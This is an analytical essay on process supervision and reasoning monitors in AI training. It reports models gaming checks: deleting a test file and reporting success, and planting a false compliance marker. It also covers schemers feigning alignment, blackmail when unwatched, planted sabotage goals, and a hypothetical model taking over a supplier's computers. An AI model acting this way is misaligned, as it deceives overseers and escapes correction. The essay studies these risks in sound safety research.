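On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade those who monitor it, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. Under this approach, a grader penalizes cheating that is visible in the model's actions and outputs, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and its findings don't affect the reward.

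OpenAI places these practices within its work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It calls them something to aspire to and admits that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, the company says it has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. It says, for example, that a model is more monitorable if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it leaves this out.

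A step grader would give that sentence a low score, which would be a benefit according to the 2023 argument for process supervision. OpenAI now wants the sentence to stay in the text, where a monitor can find it.

Outside researchers are beginning to check how well this works. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The claims they will assess include that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

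Leaving reasoning ungraded has its own risk, because the policy still learns from its results and visible actions. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, this produced a policy that cheated constantly and described the cheating in its reasoning. The approach is safer only if someone reads the reasoning, finds the flaw in the task and fixes it before the cheating becomes a habit. These fixes still put slight pressure on the reasoning, because developers fix only the flaws it reveals. Baker and colleagues also expect that leaving reasoning ungraded will reduce performance somewhat, a loss they call a monitorability tax.

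### Which kinds of process supervision this affects

The objection applies most directly to step labels when they cover the model's private chain of thought, the policy trains on them, and developers also want to monitor that text. It doesn't apply to the selection method that Lightman and colleagues used, because selection can't change how a fixed model writes, but the training that Uesato and colleagues did would push the model to write steps that score well.

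Developers could also grade only the solution a model presents, not its private reasoning. A mathematics model might explore freely in its chain of thought, then write a proof for a grader to check line by line. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest applying process supervision to only part of the chain of thought. Grading only the proof would keep most of the benefit of step grading for anyone who wants sound proofs. However, it could also affect the private reasoning, and nobody has established how much.

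Whether this objection applies to Ought's subtask systems depends on how much of each part's reasoning is graded. If people grade only the written results that the parts pass to one another, the reasoning inside each part can still be used for monitoring. But Ought wanted to keep hidden computation small, and a designer who pursued that goal by grading more and more of the inner reasoning would face the objection.

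Advance approval is the least affected. If the judge never reads the policy's private reasoning, the policy gains nothing directly from making that reasoning look innocent. Developers could have a separate monitor read the reasoning behind each proposal and keep its findings out of the reward. They would also have to withhold the reasoning from the judge, even though seeing it could help the judge score proposals more accurately.

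## Whether approving steps shapes a model's goals

Training reinforces whatever thinking led to a high-scoring step, so it shapes a model's private reasoning even when nobody grades that reasoning. Here, a model has a goal if its choices keep leading toward some outcome across many situations, including ones unlike its training. The model might learn its judges' goals, or it might learn some other goal that happens to produce steps they approve. The judges would see no difference between the two in situations like those in training.

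### What training rewards in the unseen thinking

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* gives the example of an AI that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while, then prints step 1, which is to list the technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints step 1.1, which is to search the papers and patents on lidar and group them by approach. It continues this way, with occasional audits.

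Someone reading the printouts would see only what the AI's thinking produced. Before printing the harmless line about parts, the AI could have spent an hour working out how to escape onto the internet. People supervise the process only at the points where it becomes visible. Byrnes complains that developers who assume nothing else happens between those points are relying on hope and need a plan.

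Training rewards whatever thinking makes the next printout better. If the AI notices a promising line of thought and follows it, the printout improves, so training reinforces planning and setting subgoals. Inventing a new way to brainstorm also helps, and the method can be very different from human thinking because only the printout has to make sense to people. The AI does better if it identifies what it is confused about, and if it predicts how several possible printouts would do in an audit and prints the one likely to score highest.

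Most of these are habits anyone would want in a researcher. Byrnes worries that they are also most of what an AI would need to use a printout as the first step in a long-term plan of its own. The AI would have no practice at planning outside its sealed environment, but he doubts this would stop it. A few people think about how they might influence the world outside our own if we live in a simulation, even though nothing has ever rewarded them for influencing such a world.

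The concern applies only if the AI does a lot of thinking between printouts. Byrnes worries more about an AI that thinks for an hour with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet than about a single pass through GPT-4, but he can't say where on that scale the danger begins.

### How a model could come to care about later events

Byrnes thinks a model trained with advance approval would probably care about the future, even though this training never rewards an action for what happens afterwards. A judge scores a proposal partly by what she expects it to lead to. To predict her score, the model has to form its own expectations about consequences, which will often agree with hers. So the proposals it expects to help the project will tend to score well. Training could then make the model want the project to succeed, or want some other later event that usually follows good proposals.

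This would be goal misgeneralization, because the difference between the learned and intended goals would appear only in new situations.

Byrnes concedes that training would remove such a desire if it led the model to give up approval now for something later, because the model would lose reward. But he points out that the desire would usually help the model score well, and training would then strengthen it.

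A small example shows how a desire of this kind could survive. Suppose a model chooses the proposal with the highest value of

$$s + w e,$$

where $s$ is the score it expects from the judge, $e$ is the progress it expects the project to make, and $w$ is how much it cares about that progress. The developers want $w$ to be 0. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice | Proposal | $s$ | $e$ | Value if $w = 0.5$ | Value if $w = 0.3$ |
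|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | List approaches and parts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary | Write a history of lidar | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Close | Compare suppliers' quotes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Close | Order a sample from one supplier | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| New | Continue the cost comparison | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| New | Take over a supplier's computers | 0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

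In the ordinary choice, a model picks the list of parts whether $w$ is 0, 0.3 or 0.5, so training has nothing to correct. In the close choice, the model with $w = 0.5$ orders the sample and scores 0.1 less than it could have, so training lowers $w$. But training stops lowering $w$ once it falls below 1/3, because the model then picks the proposal the judge prefers. A model with $w = 0.3$ loses no reward on either choice, and it would still take over the supplier's computers if it saw a way. Training on even closer choices would lower $w$ further, but any $w$ above zero could still change the model's decision if the opportunity were big enough.

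People audit only a few proposals, so the takeover proposal might go ahead unseen. If a judge did see it, they would give it 0, and training would correct the model. Byrnes adds that a sufficiently capable AI could succeed on its first attempt at something far outside its training, in which case the correction would come too late. He also expects the learning algorithm to keep whichever goal it finds first if several predict the rewards equally well. More training of the same kind would then do little to replace a wrong goal with the right one.

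All of this is theory about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes assumes a system that learns mainly by reinforcement, roughly as a human brain learns over a lifetime. He warns that readers who expect something more like today's language models may reach other conclusions.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky agrees that a model could still learn an unintended goal, but in a comment that Byrnes quotes, he calls this "noticeably less likely" to cause trouble than reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Outcome supervision can directly teach a model to pursue whatever successful tampering achieves. Under advance approval, a similar desire would have to arise as a by-product of predicting the judge. Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that developers who use process supervision could avoid a disaster from unintended goals even if methods for training on a model's internals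 never work.

He also suggested that process supervision might make models less likely to adopt a misleading proxy for the intended goal. Byrnes grants that this may be true, but says it would only mean that outcome supervision is even worse.

That comparison seems to matter more than Byrnes allows, since developers have to train their models somehow. In the lidar example, outcome supervision would reward the project's progress itself and push $w$ up, and an unnoticed takeover would earn the highest reward in the table. Karnofsky's reply is a good reason to prefer advance approval to outcome supervision, but it falls short of the strong reason to expect safety that Byrnes wants before anyone builds a very capable system.

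Byrnes is also optimistic about an AI that would learn almost everything by imitating human writing and almost nothing by reinforcement. Such an AI would probably plan only in ways, and for ends, that are typical of people, so it would be unlikely to plan a coup against humanity. He attributes this to imitation, not to the approval of steps. Long stretches of private brainstorming would weaken the effect, because training would reward strategies that no person would have written down. Current language models first imitate text and then undergo a lot of reinforcement learning, so they fall somewhere between the two kinds of AI that he and Karnofsky argue about.

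### Keeping the unseen part small

Ought would reduce the danger by limiting how much a system computes out of sight and how much it passes between steps in a form people can't read. Stuhlmüller and Byun think a model's goals are most likely to go wrong when it can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow. A lidar system whose parts each did one short task and passed on only plain text would have little opportunity to develop such knowledge or plan an escape.

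Byrnes would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal if an AI could do only a little unseen processing at each step. But he would also doubt that such an AI could do much useful work, because he thinks useful work depends on the AI figuring things out for itself.

The two sides disagree about whether any limit can be strict enough to be reassuring and still allow useful work, and neither proposes a figure. Ought hopes that many small parts can do useful work together even if each does only a little reasoning. That would answer Byrnes's objection, but only for tasks that people know how to divide.

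Developers would also need to revise a limit on hidden reasoning for each new model. GPT-6 Astra can work through more dependent steps than older models without writing them down, so a rule that limited hidden reasoning to what a model does before writing its next word would allow much more of it in Astra.

### Motives that training can't tell apart

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from December 2025, offers a more general way to think about which goals training produces. According to the post and its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, training selects among patterns of thinking inside a model. The patterns most likely to drive the model's behavior after deployment are those that led it to act during training in the ways that did the most to get them selected.

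Several quite different motives pass this test. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected because deployment would give it the power to achieve some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the answers a test expects.

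In the lidar project, a fitness-seeker would list the parts because the list will score well. A schemer would do it because a good record keeps it in use until it can pursue its own plans, and a kludge because it has come to prefer tidy lists. All three would write the same list and get the same score. After deployment, the schemer might disable oversight or influence how developers train later models. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to get its reward, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue a completely new strategy skillfully.

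Advance approval should make fitness-seekers less dangerous. If each reward depends only on the current step, a model that wants only reward may care only about its next score, and so have little reason to spend months gathering power. Advance approval helps much less against a schemer, which would propose whatever the judges like until its opportunity came. Developers can't tell from the scores which kind of model they have.

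*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also lists what the theory leaves out. An AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this could matter more than selection. Motives might also shift after deployment, as AIs gain memory and influence one another. Approval during training would do little to control either.

### Teaching a model why it shouldn't deceive

Developers have tried training a model to reason from a principle, then checking whether its behavior changes in situations it has never seen. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes one such experiment with Apollo Research. Both organizations were concerned that punishing deception might only teach a model to hide it better. Byrnes had already distinguished in 2023 between an AI that dislikes making dangerous plans and one that dislikes getting caught.

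Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short specification and reason about it before acting. The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model can't comply, it must refuse the task and raise the problem openly. No rationalization, such as serving a greater good, can override these rules. This method differs from step grading because it gives the model principles to reason from instead of a verdict on each step.

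The researchers defined a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the study, the goal behind a covert action could come from the instructions, follow from the situation or be the model's own. The tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them using different methods so that they wouldn't resemble the training tasks.

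The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A habit learned only for the training tasks would be unlikely to carry over so well, so this is good evidence that training a model's reasoning can change what it does elsewhere.

OpenAI also tried the method on conversations modeled on real use, where a model could deceive the user in ways such as falsely claiming to have improved their code. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, so nearly half of it remained, while about 3% of covert actions remained in the other tests. The two measurements use different methods and aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand the gap.

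One possible reason is that the models recognized the tests. When the researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove the idea that it was being tested, it took more covert actions, and when they added the idea, it took fewer. The anti-scheming training had made models more likely to recognize tests, so some of the improvement may come from that recognition. Ordinary reinforcement learning for ability also made models more likely to recognize tests, so tests of this kind will probably get harder to interpret as models improve.

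### Thoughts about graders that never reached the text

The researchers in that study relied on the models' written reasoning to learn what the models were trying to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a few training episodes in which this method would have failed, because the model seemed to reason about how a grader would score it without writing that reasoning down.

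Anthropic looked for such reasoning in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool, an activation verbalizer, is a model trained to describe in words what the activations at a single token represent. Another picks out features, patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, such as breaking a rule.

In one episode, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and defined a variable at the top of its script stating that it had used none. The variable had no function in the program. The model's text didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a "compliance marker" for potential checkers and as a trick to mislead software that inspects the code.

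In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, writing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions of that moment included worry about a penalty for deleting tests, and signs of reasoning about a grader appeared on about 10% of the tokens.

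A step grader reading the second record would have found a poor argument about redundant files and no mention of avoiding a penalty. If thoughts about the grader were guiding the model's choices, every good score that resulted would have reinforced those thoughts.

However, Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts affected what the model did. The verbalizer can invent details, and in the second case the feature method found signs that the model knew it was breaking rules, but no sign that it was reasoning about a grader. Graders had also accidentally seen some of this model's reasoning during training, which may have discouraged it from mentioning graders. Thinking about a grader also does not prove that a model has the wrong goal, since a student can think about the examiner and still want to learn the subject.

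Another episode shows how rewarding an acceptable step might teach a bad lesson. The task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which solved the problem. A judge would have had good reason to approve this step, but a feature associated with guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered it. Anthropic notes that rewarding a model for ignoring a restriction, when the model internally represents this as wrong, could lead it to ignore instructions more widely.

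Anthropic also measured how training after pretraining, the initial imitation phase, changed a model's misbehavior. They took records that ended in a bad action, cut them off just before it, and let both the pretrained model and the fully trained one continue. The fully trained model was more likely to cheat on tasks and overstep its instructions, but slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The researchers traced some of these changes to training examples that rewarded very similar behavior, and had trouble linking them to any more general change inside the model.

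That looks more like a kludge than a schemer, and Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### What internal representations add

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a simpler way to read a model's unwritten thoughts, called the Jacobian lens. It finds the words that a model is inclined to say, now or later, given its internal state. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens averages the effect of a small change in that vector on the final layer, at the same token and later ones, over a thousand texts:

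$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output stage gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the readout.

These words can have a causal role. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

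The lens also revealed goals that researchers had planted. One model had learned to sabotage code, and its internal state contained "secretly" and "fraud" even when it responded to an ordinary request with unremarkable code. In another model, trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". A step grader looking at either model's output might have seen nothing wrong.

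Anthropic also used the lens to examine how much good conduct depends on recognizing a test. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model never did so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing recognition of tests made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

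The most direct evidence on whether training on text changes anything deeper comes from what Gurnee and colleagues call counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted at work and asked to reflect. Its behavior when uninterrupted also improved measurably, although they never trained that behavior. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its internal state while it worked, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

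Training on words therefore changed the unwritten reasoning behind the model's behavior, which counts against the view that such training affects only what a model writes. But removing a few concepts brought back much of the old behavior, so the old tendencies were probably still there. The training may have added a strong reminder to be honest without changing how the model would act if that reminder were absent.

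A model can have a hidden goal even if its readout is clean. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it can read account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Rewarding clean readouts might also teach a model to produce them even when it has a hidden goal, just as grading written reasoning can teach a model to leave things out. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's features and sometimes fixed training problems this revealed, but it never used the features as a reward.

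### Telling a changed goal from changed wording

Training on text can change more than wording. It reduced covert actions in unfamiliar tests and changed the unwritten reasoning behind a model's behavior. The changes look more like a set of dispositions, some of which depend on what the model is processing at the time, than a goal that holds in every situation. None of these studies trained a model by step approval and then examined its goals, so the evidence about process supervision is indirect.

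A direct experiment could start with a model whose unintended goal is already known, such as the one trained to sabotage code. Researchers would train one copy by approving its steps, a second on results alone, and a third only to imitate the wording of approved steps. They would then give each copy programming tasks in which it could sabotage the code and nobody seemed likely to check. In some of these tests, they would change what the copy had written or its internal representations.

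| Test | If only the wording changed | If the goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the copy's reasoning with the same neutral text | Sabotage returns | Sabotage stays rare |
| Suppress its internal recognition of tests | Sabotage returns | Sabotage stays rare |
| Read its internal state during ordinary requests | "Secretly" and "fraud" still appear | They fade |

Researchers would also need to apply random changes of the same size to the copies' internal states, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because any such change might disrupt behavior. If sabotage returned in the copy trained by step approval but not after the random changes, the training probably left the goal in place. If sabotage stayed rare in every test, that would be encouraging, though a goal researchers planted may be easier to remove than one that training produced by accident. The tests would also have to include large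 opportunities, since the lidar model with $w = 0.3$ would pass any test in which the opportunity was too small.

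## The limit set by what judges can approve

Most of the earlier objections concern bad steps that judges approve. Even if judges rarely approve such steps and the model has no goal except their approval, as advocates of step approval hope, much of the model's ability could go unused. The model gains nothing by finding a step that is better than its judge can recognize, because the judge will score that step no higher than an ordinary one and may score it lower.

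Byrnes thinks the resulting alignment tax would be very high for future systems, perhaps even infinite, meaning that an AI trained by advance approval couldn't accomplish anything significant. In 2023 he conceded that the tax might be zero or negative for the AI of the time, which wasn't very good at figuring things out. He also worried that there were good counterarguments he hadn't looked hard enough to find.

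### What the judge doesn't know about the project

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the judge would need to know a lot about aerospace engineering, metallurgy and the project so far to recognize that.

Training can teach the AI to send the email that would advance the project only if the judge can tell that email apart from the alternatives. Seeing that its question is reasonable isn't enough, because a thousand other emails might look just as reasonable, and the AI has no preference of its own for the one that would help.

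Byrnes compares the AI to a person who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before she presses Send, and that her boss will then send her to heaven or hell depending on how good the email looks. Managing an indifferent employee is a poor guide to this situation, because an employee who doesn't care about a project still knows that people will answer her emails and that she'll see her boss next week.

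The judge could catch up on the project before each audit, but this can take a lot of work. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and the judge audits 2% of them. If each audit means redoing the project up to that point, which is half of it on average, the 20 audits take as much work as doing the whole project ten times. A judge who followed the project from the start would avoid the repetition, but she would have to keep up with the AI throughout.

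### What the AI doesn't know

In Byrnes's next example from the lidar project, the AI writes that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and proposes to buy the relevant safety standard for $225. The judge can't tell whether the AI is really unsure. The AI may already know the answer from something else it read, and claim to be uncertain because such requests score well.

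Suppose a mistake about the limit would cost the project $10,000. If the AI's current answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, the standard is worth $5,000. If the chance is 1%, the standard is worth $100, which is less than its price. The AI can write the same request in both cases, and the judge would then have to give both the same score. Training therefore teaches the AI to ask for information when a judge would expect it to be uncertain, whether or not it is. Byrnes considers this a serious handicap.

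To address this problem, developers could try to read the AI's uncertainty from its internal state, though they would need to measure how sure it is of one particular fact. They could also train it to report its confidence accurately on questions with known answers, and hope it stays accurate on questions without known answers. This training might help a lot, but it would be outcome supervision for one narrow skill.

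### Move 37

Byrnes's third case is a good step taken for reasons that people can't follow. His example comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players generally thought that such a move, so early in the game, gave the opponent too much territory along the edge.

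One of the two English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game and went on to win the match four games to one.

One of AlphaGo's networks learned from records of human games to predict which moves people would play. It estimated the chance of a person choosing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move anyway because its search also used a network that estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. That network learned from the results of games AlphaGo played against itself.

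If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by step approval, with professionals scoring each move before the program played it, they would seldom have been asked to score move 37. If the program drew 1,000 candidate moves from the network that imitated people, there would be about a 10% chance that move 37 was among them. When it was, professionals who reacted like the commentators would have scored it below several conventional moves, and training would have made it even rarer.

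More careful judges might have approved move 37. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, was watching the game and came to admire how the stone worked with others on the board. So the move was hard for people to find and easy to dismiss, but people could come to understand it. It is an example of a good move that quick approval would reject, but weaker evidence that patient approval would reject such moves too.

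Go is also a very favorable case for outcome supervision. A program can determine the winner exactly, and AlphaGo could win only by playing well, so rewarding results sacrificed no safety. An AI that manages a company's sales could find its own equivalent of move 37, but the same training might teach it to inflate the sales figures. Byrnes allows that we may want to rule out actions people can't understand, but he insists that doing so makes an AI less capable.

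### How a judge can train a system better than herself

The main reply to Byrnes is that judging is often easier than producing. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A reader who couldn't write a good story can often tell which of two story ideas is better. A model trained on such judgments learns to produce what the judge likes most rather than to imitate the judge, so its work may be far better than anything she could produce.

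A simple model shows how much she can gain. Suppose an AI makes $N$ proposals, and measure both their true value $V$ and the judge's score $S$ in standard deviations from the average. If both are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the true value is

$$V = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U,$$

where $U$ is the part of the value that the judge can't see, also with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the proposal with the highest $S$. Because $U$ has nothing to do with her score, it averages 0 in the proposal she picks, so the expected true value of that proposal is

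$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \rho \cdot E(N),$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 proposals, $E(N)$ is 3.24.

| Proposals | Perfect judge | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 2.43 | 0.49 |

If a judge picks the best-looking of 1,000 proposals, and her ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the proposals' true value, she can expect her pick to be 1.62 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 95% of them. She might be unable to write even an average proposal herself. Developers can then train the AI to make proposals like the one she chose, so that the next 1,000 are better on average, and repeat the process.

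In this model, a judge's ignorance increases the number of proposals needed but doesn't limit how good the chosen proposal can be. As long as $\rho$ is above zero, more proposals always help, because $E(N)$ has no upper limit. But $E(N)$ grows very slowly, so the number needed rises steeply as the judge gets worse. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs nearly 600 proposals to do as well as a perfect judge does with ten, and more than ten billion to match a perfect judge with 1,000.

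### When more proposals stop helping

The tax turns into a ceiling if $\rho$ falls to zero, and training can push it there. Suppose a proposal's value is the sum of a part the judge sees perfectly and an independent part she can't see at all, and that the two vary equally at first. The correlation $\rho$ between her judgment and the true value is then 0.71. As training continues, the AI learns to do well on everything she can see, so its proposals differ less in the visible part. When that part varies half as much as at first, the correlation drops to 0.45. When it varies a tenth as much, the correlation is 0.10, and even choosing among a million proposals would gain her only about half a standard deviation in true value.

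As the AI improves, its proposals come to differ mainly in ways the judge can't assess, even though she is no worse at her job. An ordinary chess player can reliably tell a beginner's moves from a grandmaster's, but can't pick the best of three moves that a grandmaster is considering. A correlation between the judge's ratings and the quality of ordinary proposals is therefore weak evidence of how useful she will be once the AI is very good.

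A judge's scores can even be negatively correlated with quality among unusual proposals. If a judge marks down everything unfamiliar, and the best remaining ideas are unfamiliar, training on her scores makes the AI worse.

The formula also leaves out proposals built to exploit the judge. Suppose that 1 proposal in 10,000 contains a trick that makes it outscore every honest proposal, although its true value is −2, and that the judge's correlation on the honest ones is 0.5. The expected value of the winner is 1.22 with 100 proposals and rises slightly to 1.28 with 1,000. With 10,000, the proposals are more likely than not to include at least one trick, and the expected value falls to −0.56. Training makes the problem worse, because a trick that wins becomes more common.

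A mediocre judge can train an AI to do significant work, so the reply succeeds against the strongest form of Byrnes's claim. But training on her scores isn't guaranteed to keep improving the AI until it is far better than she is. For that, her judgment has to improve too.

### Judges with AI assistants

The obvious way to improve a judge is to give her an AI assistant. In the airplane project, an assistant could read the whole project record and tell her that some test bolts cracked last week, that badly tempered steel can be brittle, and that nobody has asked the supplier about it. The email would then make sense to her.

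But developers have to train the assistant too. If they reward it for explanations that judges approve of, the training doesn't encourage true explanations that judges can't follow, so the same limit applies to the assistant's help. If they reward it for helping projects succeed, the incentive to tamper with results returns through the assistant. They could give the judge a second assistant to check the first, but they would have to train that one as well.

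This regress can end if each question is easier than the last, because it can then reach a question a person can answer without help. Checking whether an explanation is accurate, for example, may be easier than checking whether a proposal is good. In the airplane project, the chain might end with the judge looking at the photographs of the cracked bolts. It can also end with an assistant trained on results in a field where tampering is impossible, such as Go. But some questions may not break down into easier ones, and a long chain gives more opportunities for error.

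The gain also depends on whether the assistants share the judge's errors. A judge whose correlation is 0.5 has errors with three times the variance of the true values. If developers averaged the scores of 16 such judges with independent errors, the correlation would rise to 0.92, and the best of 1,000 proposals would be worth 2.97 instead of 1.62. If half of each judge's error variance were common to all of them, the correlation would reach only 0.62, or 0.63 with an unlimited number of judges. Assistants trained on similar text to please similar people will probably share many errors.

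If the AI's earlier proposals turned out well, the judge could also approve steps she doesn't understand, much as people trust a good doctor. But this has the same weakness as retraining her on results, since the AI could have earned her trust by tampering with the results.

### Teaching people what machines have found

Developers can also raise the limit by teaching judges ideas that machines have discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself.

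Researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activations by comparing lines of play its search selected with lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

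Four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The study also left out every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so we can't tell from it how much of what AlphaZero knows is teachable. Still, some of the strongest players alive picked up ideas from a machine in a short time, which is encouraging.

Even modest teaching could be valuable. Raising a judge's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of the best of 1,000 proposals from 1.62 to 1.94. Without the teaching, she would need more than 11,000 proposals to do as well.

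But this approach needs a machine that has already found the ideas. AlphaZero found them because its training rewarded winning, whether or not anyone approved of its moves. Teaching people these ideas can let a system trained by approval catch up with one trained on results, but only in fields where somebody has been willing to train on results first, which was harmless in chess.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

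In October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians far more AI-generated work to judge than they could follow. It published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in fields from number theory to computer science. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had given its AI agents about 4,000 problems, and 127 of the 372 they solved came with code that lets a computer check the logic.

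That code is written in Lean, a language for stating proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (November 29, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The October count comes to 34%, but the two figures may count results differently, so it isn't clear how much checking OpenAI added in between.

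One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked toward a proof for many years. Few people could be better qualified to judge one. She told him the manuscript felt like something written by a person on psychedelics, with much that was unclear and earlier work mentioned without explanation. The result does have a proof in Lean, so a judge with her first impression would have given low marks to an argument whose formal version a computer had accepted.

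Other experts reacted similarly. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

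This looks like move 37 on a much larger scale, but some of the difficulty probably comes from bad writing rather than from arguments beyond human understanding. If the model had been trained on Moshkovitz's scores, it might have found the same proof and explained it better, or it might have avoided the argument. Nobody has trained a comparable model on approval alone, so we can't tell from the manuscripts which would happen.

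They also show why judges shouldn't simply trust what they can't follow. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's account credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof.

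TheZvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. The withdrawn manuscripts came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs. In the first days, the small number of errors found was weak evidence, since hardly anyone had understood the proofs well enough to find a subtle one. The argument will become stronger if the results survive a year or two of scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found a formal verification for only one of the 30 manuscripts he looked at in his own field, and he expects acceptance to take time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

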